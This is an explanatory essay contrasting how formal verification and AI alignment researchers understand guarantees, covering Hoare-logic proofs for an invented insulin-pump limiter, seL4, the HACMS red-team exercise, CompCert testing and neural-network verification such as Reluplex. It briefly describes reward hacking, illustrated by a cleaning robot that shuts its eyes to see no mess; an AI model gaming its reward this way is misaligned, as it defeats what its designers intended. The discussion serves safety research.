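# What Formal Verification Researchers and AI Alignment Researchers Count as a Guarantee

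## The two research communities and what a guarantee claims

A guarantee about a computer system is a claim that the system will behave acceptably, together with its assumptions and supporting evidence. Two groups of researchers try to provide guarantees, but they mean different things by the word. Formal verification researchers use it when they have a mathematical proof that a system meets a written requirement. Alignment researchers, who work on AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, rely mostly on tests, monitoring and reviewed arguments, and they disagree about whether any of these counts as a guarantee. Both groups want assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is acceptable, based on any kind of evidence.

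The difference matters in practice because one product can now contain both kinds of system. A car or a medical device may run ordinary code alongside a component that learned its behaviour from data, and a buyer who hears that the whole product is "guaranteed safe" needs to know which part the seller means.

### Formal verification

Formal verification belongs to formal methods, a branch of computer science that grew out of mathematical logic and the theory of programming. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol defined formal methods broadly as the use of mathematics to specify, develop and verify software and hardware. Its researchers train in logic and algorithms and publish at peer-reviewed conferences such as Computer Aided Verification (CAV) and Principles of Programming Languages (POPL).

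Formal verification researchers start from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification for a sorting program might require the output to contain exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Researchers verify the program by proving that a model of it, meaning a mathematical description, satisfies the specification in every case the specification covers. In AI, "model" usually means the learned system itself, which regularly causes confusion. A proof about the sorting program covers every list, including those a tester never tried. The proof method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when the property is false of the model examined. A sound method may still reject a correct program or run out of time before it reaches an answer.

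These researchers fear bugs, where a program departs from its specification, perhaps in a way no tester would ever find. Demand for their work comes from industries where a bug can kill people or cost a lot of money. The experts in the survey named aerospace, railways, nuclear power and chip design. In several of these, an outside regulator asks for evidence and has to certify a product before anyone may use it.

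Even among formal methods experts, who have every reason to favour their own field, many do not think proof is the only way to establish trust. Garavel and colleagues surveyed 130 of them in June 2020, and 62% said that designing trustworthy systems without formal methods was probably or definitely impossible. The rest thought it possible, and fifteen comments cited systems that people already trust, such as aeroplanes, that were designed without formal methods. Only 3% called the field's effect on industrial software development an outright success, though another 64% called it a partial success.

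### AI alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than people. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article about the field in the AI news publication Transformer, the field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject into universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological paper, traces the field's intellectual background to effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of risks to human survival.

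Many alignment researchers have a background in machine learning, and others entered the field through mentoring programmes outside universities. They work mostly at AI companies and non-profits, and publish on preprint servers and two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Many of them consider conferences too slow, since even the fastest take about three months.

They mostly study neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts the weights automatically until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Nobody can tell what the network will do by reading its weights. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can use what it learned to answer questions, write programs or operate other software.

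Alignment researchers have no readable program to examine, so they study behaviour. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do on chosen inputs or tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. The failure researchers fear most differs from a bug in that the system does exactly what its training rewarded, but the reward was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. In the extreme case, the system is more capable than the people who would have to correct it.

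The demand for assurance is less settled in AI than in aviation. Non-profits such as METR evaluate the most advanced models, but the companies also check "their own homework", as Transformer puts it. Much of the outside money comes from a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

### Two agendas from the summer of 2016

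The two communities met in June 2016, when Carnegie Mellon University and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a public workshop on AI safety, with a technical meeting the day before. In their announcement, Carnegie Mellon's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers asked how AI researchers and assurance researchers might collaborate and promised a call for white papers. The programme, Carnegie Mellon's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), lists Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, among the speakers on 27 June, and Jeannette Wing, a formal methods researcher then at Microsoft, in a session on mathematical models the next day.

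Four months earlier, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had pointed to seL4, a mathematically verified operating-system kernel, and suggested that researchers might also verify an AI system if it consisted of separate modules whose individual guarantees combine. A large neural network does not divide into such modules, and that summer's two agendas deal with this difficulty in opposite ways.

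Amodei brought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which was a few days old. Olah (2016) had announced it on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system does unexpected harm. It lists five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

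- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way across the room, and its objective does not mention vases.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to judge every object for it.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
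- Distributional shift: it learned to clean on a factory floor and brings the same harsh chemicals into an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for each problem, which show what would have counted as progress. A researcher would test a remedy for side effects by putting a simulated agent in a room full of vases, randomly rearranged each time, to see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. The final test would be whether the remedy transfers to entirely new applications. For oversight, the researcher would reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts and check whether the agent learns nearly as well as when it sees the reward every time. For distributional shift, a speech recogniser trained on one standard dataset should still estimate its own uncertainty accurately when the speech is noisy or the accent is unfamiliar.

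None of this is proof. Amodei and colleagues admired the formal verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system but wrote that such verification is "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. They still thought it valuable for parts of a system, as a defence against some kinds of reward hacking. They also borrowed the software engineer's idea of a contract to describe what is wrong with learned systems. Under the implicit contract of most machine learning, a system need only work well if the conditions of use exactly match the conditions of training. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds. Their list was still in use in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* compared three of its definitions with a real case each.

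Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published a white paper from the formal verification side, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, in July 2016 and revised it in October 2017. Their goal was "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" with respect to mathematical requirements. They began from the standard procedure in formal verification, which takes three inputs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment, and a property *Φ*. The verifier checks whether *S* satisfies *Φ* in *E*. If it does not, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which *Φ* fails.

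Machine learning complicates all three inputs. Researchers usually let the environment *E* include more behaviour than can really occur, because a system that is safe against the larger set is safe against the smaller one. But in rush-hour traffic, *E* would contain so many impossible manoeuvres that the verifier would overwhelm its users with false alarms. The system *S* keeps changing as it learns. Seshia and colleagues found even a frozen network with thousands of parameters challenging to model, and language models now have billions. The specification *Φ* is difficult because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Two further challenges were to build faster engines that can handle probabilities and degrees as well as yes and no, and to develop design methods that produce correct systems from the start.

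To get around the missing definition, they advised specifying the behavior of the whole car and leaving the learned component without an exact specification of its own. A requirement such as "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write down and does not mention machine learning. The designers should then work out a set of assumptions *A* about the environment under which the car satisfies *Φ*, and have the car monitor *A* as it drives. An acceptable solution would therefore be a theorem that the car satisfies *Φ* when *A* holds, plus a monitor that detects when *A* fails. They also extended the term "formal verification" to cover simulations that search for violations of a formal specification without proving that none exist.

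Seshia and colleagues cited the Google paper and called the two perspectives complementary, and they do largely overlap. The case of the robot in the wrong building, for example, involves an environment that *E* left out. But the vase example shows that the two groups disagree about where the difficulty lies. Seshia and colleagues need somebody to write down *Φ*, and they picked a case where that is easy. For Amodei and colleagues, writing it down is already difficult, because an office holds countless things that a robot could damage and no designer will list them all. Proving that the robot satisfies an incomplete list would not solve that problem.

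The two communities overlap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes obtaining quantitative safety guarantees for AI from a mathematical description of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its seventeen authors include the verification researchers Seshia, Wing and Clark Barrett. One of the proposal's sharpest critics, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he is "not against formal verification". However, the communities use some of the same terms differently. In formal methods, a "safety property" technically means a requirement that some bad thing never happens, and Dalrymple and colleagues added a footnote saying they meant the looser sense common in AI.

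### An insulin pump and four questions

An invented example illustrates the differences. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a pump that delivers insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Every five minutes, a neural network takes in recent readings from a glucose sensor and proposes a dose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so each proposal passes through a limiter before it reaches the motor. The limiter is a short piece of ordinary code whose only rule is that any twelve consecutive doses, an hour's worth, may total no more than four units. If the last eleven doses total 3.4 units and the network proposes 1.0, the limiter passes on 0.6.

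Four questions bring out what any claimed guarantee, for this pump or for anything else, amounts to.

1. What object is it about? It may concern code, the weights of a network, a single output, or effects in the world.
2. What does it assume?
3. How strong is it? A claim may cover all cases, put a ceiling on the probability of failure, or only estimate that probability.
4. Who can check it?

Suppose the manufacturer states that the limiter never passes on more than four units in an hour. This is a claim about code, and it assumes that the clock keeps time, that the processor executes the code correctly and that the motor delivers the dose specified by the code. If the manufacturer proves this claim, the proof covers every sequence of proposals the network could produce, because it does not depend on the network. A sceptic can check the proof with a proof checker, a small program that mechanically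 tests whether each step is valid and gives the same answer on the sceptic's computer as on the manufacturer's. The sceptic still has to read the specification and decide whether four units is a sensible limit.

Now suppose the manufacturer instead states that the network's doses never drove a patient's blood sugar dangerously low in 10,000 simulated days. This claim is about the network's outputs and their effects on simulated patients. Applying it to real patients requires assuming that the simulated ones resemble them in their meals and illnesses as well as their physiology. The claim supports an estimate of the failure rate but doesn't rule out any particular failure. An outsider needs both the network and the simulator to check it, and a company may be unwilling to share either.

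The simulation result is weaker evidence about something the wearer cares about more. A wearer whose blood sugar is already low after a long run could receive four units within the hour, and the limiter would still have met its specification. The engineers could write a better specification that lowers the cap when the glucose reading falls. Their proof would establish more about the wearer's safety, but it would also have to assume that the sensor reads correctly.

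## Proof that a program meets its specification

The insulin pump's limiter is short enough to verify by hand. Alan Turing proved a small program correct this way in 1948, as McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, and John von Neumann used the same method. Robert Floyd generalized it in 1967. Two years later, Tony Hoare turned it into a few rules for reasoning about program text, and verification researchers still use his notation.

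A Hoare triple has the form {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, where *C* is a piece of code. The precondition *P* is a statement about the program's variables before *C* runs, and the postcondition *Q* is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if *P* is true at the start and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true at the end. It doesn't cover runs that start with *P* false. For example, {*x* = 3} *x* := *x* + 1 {*x* = 4} is a true triple, where ":=" means "set to".

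### A proof for the limiter

The limiter counts in tenths of a unit so that it handles only whole numbers, and the cap of four units an hour becomes 40. Let *p* be the dose the network proposes, *s* the total of the last eleven doses, and *d* the dose sent to the motor.

```
1   if p < 0 then p := 0
2   room := 40 - s
3   if p > room then d := room else d := p
```

With the earlier figures (*s* = 34 and *p* = 10), *d* is 6. The manufacturer wants to prove the general case:

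{*s* ≤ 40} limiter {*d* ≥ 0 and *s* + *d* ≤ 40}

Three of Hoare's rules are enough for this proof. A statement holds after an assignment such as *d* := *room* if the same statement, with *d* replaced by *room*, held before it. The proof for each line can assume what was proved for the line before. A line with "if" and "else" requires two proofs of the postcondition, one assuming that the test is true and one assuming that it is false.

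1. After line 1, *p* ≥ 0. If *p* was negative, the line set it to 0, and otherwise it was at least 0 already. The line does not touch *s*, so *s* ≤ 40 still holds.
2. After line 2, *room* = 40 − *s*. Since *s* ≤ 40, *room* ≥ 0.
3. Suppose *p* > *room* at line 3. The code sets *d* to *room*, so the two things to check are *room* ≥ 0, which is step 2, and *s* + *room* ≤ 40, which holds because *s* + (40 − *s*) = 40.
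4. Suppose instead that *p* ≤ *room*. The code sets *d* to *p*. Step 1 gives *p* ≥ 0, and *s* + *p* ≤ *s* + *room* = 40.

The triple is therefore true for every whole number the network could propose, however absurd.

The proof so far covers a single dose. After each dose, the pump drops the oldest of its eleven recorded doses, *o*, and records *d*, so the new total is *s* − *o* + *d*. The limiter has ensured that *s* + *d* ≤ 40, and *o* is not negative because the limiter never produces a negative dose. The new total is therefore at most 40, and the precondition holds again five minutes later. A new pump starts with eleven zeros. By induction, every run starts with *s* ≤ 40, and no twelve consecutive doses total more than four units. A condition that is true at the start and that every run preserves, such as *s* ≤ 40, is called an invariant.

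Suppose the engineers had left out line 1 and had also forgotten to require *d* ≥ 0. If the network proposes −30, the motor delivers nothing, because it cannot draw insulin back out of the patient, but the pump records −30. At the next dose *room* is 70, and the limiter can pass seven units at once. Both doses satisfy *s* + *d* ≤ 40, so the proof would be valid even though the pump was dangerous.

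### What the proof leaves out

Even with line 1 in place, a patient can be harmed even if the proof has no mistakes. The maximum may be wrong. Four units an hour might suit an adult but be far too much for a small child, and the same proof works with 400 in place of 40. The glucose sensor may also be faulty. If it reads too high all day, the network may keep proposing large doses, and the limiter will pass up to 96 units in 24 hours without exceeding the hourly maximum.

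In those two cases the theorem remains true of the pump. In others it fails, because the proof covers only the program text, not the machine the patient wears. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, might mistranslate the comparison in line 3. Or the pump's memory might reset to eleven zeros when the wearer changes the battery ten minutes after a dose of four units. The limiter would then allow four more. The induction started from a new pump that had delivered no doses, but this pump has delivered a dose that its memory no longer records.

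The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the real system. For the limiter, it includes the clock, the processor, the motor, the compiler, the start-up code, the proof checker and the specification with its number 40.

### The dispute over whether such proofs guarantee anything

The best-known attack on program verification appeared before anyone had verified a working system. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading an informal proof, explaining it to colleagues, generalising it and using it, rather than by checking a long chain of formal logic. Their confidence grows as the result survives. Mistakes are common, but other mathematicians catch them. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, for example, stood for eleven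 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The paper argued that a program verification, with its thousands of lines of tedious symbols, would never get that attention, so people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

They had a point about how mathematics works. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern reports an estimate by Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results in the papers under review were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. But the conclusion about programs is much less convincing now, because with a proof checker nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, which may now be an AI system. People still have to read some material, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

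De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no real program would ever pass an automatic verifier: "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" That prediction turned out to be false, but their other objections have held up better. A requirement begins as an informal idea and a program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other, which no proof covers. For the pump, that step is the decision to write 40. They also feared that designers who believed in a proof would remove the safeguards that limit the damage from failures. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

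Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, replied that November in a *Letter to the Editor*. He wrote that the three had made some excellent observations but had presented a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive enthusiasts advocated. He added that there were, unfortunately, quite a few such enthusiasts.

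Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that logic can settle what is true of an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and we can learn how such a process will behave only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

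In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man. They wrote that verification researchers did not claim an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that many technical papers stated the limits carefully. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims. He said that he objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could guarantee performance. In a later exchange, he protested that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

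The two sides appear to agree on the logic. Both accept that a proof about code supports a conclusion about a machine only if certain assumptions about the machine hold. They disagree about how strong a guarantee the word "verification" implies. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. If the specification is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. The refutation works, but it also shows that a buyer who has not seen the specification learns little from the word "verified".

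In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of these arguments, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described different "cultures of proving". For most mathematicians a proof is an argument that convinces other specialists, while for many computer scientists it is a sequence of steps that a machine can check. The meaning of the word was also disputed in a British lawsuit over VIPER, a microprocessor that government researchers had designed for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised a proof that the chip met its specification. Charter Technologies, a firm that had licensed the design, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, arguing that the proofs covered only part of the path from specification to circuit. The firm went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what a customer may expect from a "proof".

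### seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine every other program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel limited to the functions that need that access. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). The proof and its supporting libraries total 200,000 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle.

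The theorem is that the abstract specification allows everything the C code can do. Any Hoare triple that holds for the specification therefore also holds for the C code, so engineers can study the 4,900-line specification and apply their conclusions to the kernel. The theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, provided the assumptions hold. The method is the same as for the limiter, but on a far larger scale. Klein and colleagues proved conditions before and after each function and more than 150 invariants, and the invariants took most of the effort.

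Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and eleven into work specific to seL4. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take six. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

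Klein and colleagues also measured the work needed to re-verify seL4 after a change. De Millo and colleagues had expected such work to make verification impractical, as they saw no reason to believe that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. Adding one simple new function to seL4 took less than a week of extra proof work. A change that cut across the whole kernel affected under 5% of the code and took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. That is a lot of work, but it did not make verification impractical. By 2014, when Klein, Andronick and colleagues published *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, the team had kept the proof up to date through almost a decade of development. Program size is a harder limit. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the proofs run to well over a million lines and the effort grows with the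 square of the specification's length. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

In 2009 the seL4 proof depended on the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches (small, fast memories inside the processor) and the hardware. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler. The others are the main entries in the project's current, more detailed list, *What the Proofs Assume*.

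| Assumption | How it could fail | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | They mistranslate the C code | Off the list for supported processors |
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm | A programmer makes a mistake | Still on the list |
| Start-up code, about 1,200 lines | The kernel begins in a bad state | Still on the list, though the team verified an earlier version |
| Management of caches and address translation | The processor uses out-of-date information | Still on the list |
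| Hardware | A chip is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes memory | Still on the list |
| Devices that write directly to memory | A device overwrites the kernel | Still on the list; engineers must verify the drivers |

Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2018) describe in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* how the seL4 proof stopped relying on the assumption that the compiler is correct. A separate set of tools examines the compiler's output and proves that the machine code does what the main proof took the C code to do. If the compiler makes a mistake in translating the kernel, this second proof fails. They did not verify the compiler itself, which is far larger than seL4.

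The team also narrowed the gap between the specification and what its authors intended by proving that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that a program running on seL4 cannot read or change another's data without permission, or block its access to resources. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, which the developers know is false. The model leaves out timing, so the proof cannot rule out a program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because the expectation is "inherently informal and thus not formally verifiable", a point De Millo and colleagues had made 47 years earlier.

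The seL4 project reports that in more than fifteen years of tests and use, nobody has found a case where verified code departed from its specification. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code. In July 2026, seL4 (2026) announced that version 16.0.0 fixed a critical fault present in every earlier version, including verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough authority could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still valid despite this fault, because it assumed correct cache maintenance.

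### HACMS: verified software under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to find out whether formal methods could keep professional attackers out of real vehicles. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a red team of penetration testers had six weeks at a time to break into each vehicle. The team had all the documentation and source code but was not allowed to use physical attacks or hardware faults.

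The red team began with the original vehicles to set a baseline. They made a small quadcopter ignore its operator in flight, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The team compromised it within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

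The engineers then rebuilt the software over three 18-month phases. For the quadcopter, they wrote about 80,000 lines of code in languages that rule out common memory errors, and proved that the quadcopter would discard any message without valid credentials. The red team could not break in. In the second phase, both aircraft ran seL4, which isolated the critical software from an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. The engineers gave the red team full control of the Linux system from the start, but after six weeks the team had not broken out of it. During one flight, the team destroyed the camera application, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. In the last phase, attacks on the helicopter from an infected USB device and tampered camera software also failed.

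This is impressive evidence, since the attackers knew everything about the design and had succeeded easily before. But it comes from testing, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs, because the engineers also added encryption and message checks to a hobby quadcopter that had almost no security. Full proofs of correctness covered only some components. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, and most of the tool that assembled the final software was unverified too. The requirements also treated any command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft, so a thief with the right credentials would have succeeded. The red team concluded that the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack".

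The insulin pump needs the same kind of protection. In 2011 Jerome Radcliffe showed that he could wirelessly hack his own pump and make it deliver the wrong doses. The limiter's proof assumes that nothing else changes *s* between doses, and a kernel like seL4 could enforce this by isolating the limiter's memory from the network and the radio.

### Where verified systems have failed

Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert, a C compiler, at INRIA, the French computer science institute, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. The program and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years, far less than the seL4 kernel. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because a compiler's specification is short, while a kernel's takes thousands of lines, and because a compiler works in separate stages, so Leroy could prove each stage correct on its own.

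In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, since different outputs mean that at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code.

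Csmith also found faults in CompCert, but only in places the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the source text and which Leroy had not yet verified. Others were in the description of the processor, which the proof assumed to be correct. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no bugs in the middle stages, where other compilers had many. By early 2011 the version of CompCert in development was "the only compiler we have tested for which Csmith cannot find wrong-code errors". A blog run by Lipton, one of the three critics of 1979, reproduced this finding in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

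Csmith remained useful afterwards. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer thanked Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, for finding cases where a later version of the compiler stopped with an internal error. Such failures do not contradict the theorem, which covers only the code CompCert produces, but they may still matter to a programmer who needs the program compiled.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 faults, some serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, two were in the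 verification tools, and none were in the verified protocol code.

The faults in the specifications and tools are more worrying than those in the connecting code, which engineers at least know they left unverified. If the specification is wrong, the proof succeeds and the system still does the wrong thing, as the pump would with a cap of 400. A faulty tool can report success when no valid proof exists, so Isabelle's designers kept the code that must be trusted small and allowed a separate checker to test Isabelle's proofs.

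When verification researchers call a system verified, they claim certainty relative to a named trusted base, which needs other evidence, such as tests. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some test the cache operations and other parts that the proof assumes are correct. Others test code the team has already verified, to check whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

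## Proofs about neural networks

The limiter's proof holds whatever the network outputs, but the manufacturer may also want to prove something about the network itself. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function made of multiplications, additions and a simple non-linear step. The most common non-linear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The manufacturer can in principle prove things about such a function, but it is hard to find a property worth proving and to finish the proof in a reasonable time.

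### Local robustness

Much of this research concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, for a distance *δ*, if its output stays acceptable for every input within *δ* of *x*. If the network sorts inputs into classes, an acceptable output is usually the same class as for *x*. Distance is often the largest change to any single number in the input, so every pixel of a photograph may change at once, each by up to *δ*.

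Local robustness became a concern around 2013, when researchers found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Others then proposed training methods that seemed to prevent this, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that stronger attacks defeated many of them. A proof of local robustness rules out every attack that changes the input by at most *δ*.

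If the glucose sensor can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction, the pump's manufacturer could use such a proof to show that no error in that range can push the proposed dose above some limit.

### Interval bounds and branch and bound

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how these proofs work and why they become expensive:

```
h1 = ReLU(2x - 1)
h2 = ReLU(1 - x)
y  = h1 + h2
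```

Suppose *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and that the output *y* must not exceed 0.75. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the whole range of *x* through the network.

1. 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h1* lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. 1 − *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so *h2* does too.
3. *y* therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

The proof fails because 0.8 is more than 0.75, even though the network's output never exceeds 0.75. When *x* is 0.5 or less, *h1* is 0 and *y* equals 1 − *x*. When *x* is above 0.5, *y* equals (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*), which simplifies to *x*. In both cases, *y* lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The bound of 0.8 is sound because *y* never exceeds it, but it is loose because it adds the largest *h1*, which occurs at *x* = 0.6, to the largest *h2*, which occurs at *x* = 0.4, and *x* cannot have both values at once.

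Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. On the left half, *h1* is 0 and *h2* is at most 0.6, so *y* is at most 0.6. On the right half, *h1* is at most 0.2 and *h2* is at most 0.5, so *y* is at most 0.7. Both bounds are below 0.75, so the property holds for the whole range. A stricter limit of 0.65 would require one more split, at 0.55.

Researchers call this method branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each piece, sets aside the pieces that pass and splits the rest again. It stops when every piece has passed or when it finds an input that breaks the limit. A verifier is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete. Splitting can make it complete but requires more computation.

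Splitting input ranges can produce an enormous number of pieces. Halving the range of one input makes two pieces, halving the ranges of ten inputs makes 1,024, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Many verifiers therefore split on the ReLUs instead, treating each as either inactive (its output is 0) or active (its output equals its input). With *n* ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Deeper networks are harder still, because each layer starts from ranges that the previous layer has already made too wide.

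Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A verifier can keep a formula for each quantity in terms of the input, instead of just a range. On the right half of the example both ReLUs are active, so the formulas add up to *y* = *x*, and the verifier gets the exact maximum of 0.6 without splitting further.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a verifier could handle networks with 300 ReLUs without checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had managed 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex searches the given region for a counterexample. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and runs the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. During the search, it temporarily allows the two values to violate the ReLU relation, then corrects them. It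 splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is true.

Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision avoidance system whose verification Amodei and colleagues had admired. Engineers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn left or right.

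For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved in just under eight hours that they never advise "clear of conflict" in a set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took four and a half days for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the error was in the specification. All the properties concern the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

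The paper also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the solution is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. The proof shows how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a famous NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of conditions, each of which needs at least one of three yes-or-no statements to be true. If *q1*, *q2* and *q3* are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a condition:

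1 − max(0, 1 − (*q1* + *q2* + *q3*))

This test equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up *n* of these tests outputs *n* exactly when all the conditions hold. So a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and nobody has found an algorithm that can do that. This result is about the worst case, though, and the networks engineers train may be much easier to verify. The method is still in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

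### How large a network can researchers verify?

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition held every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports the results for seven tools. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

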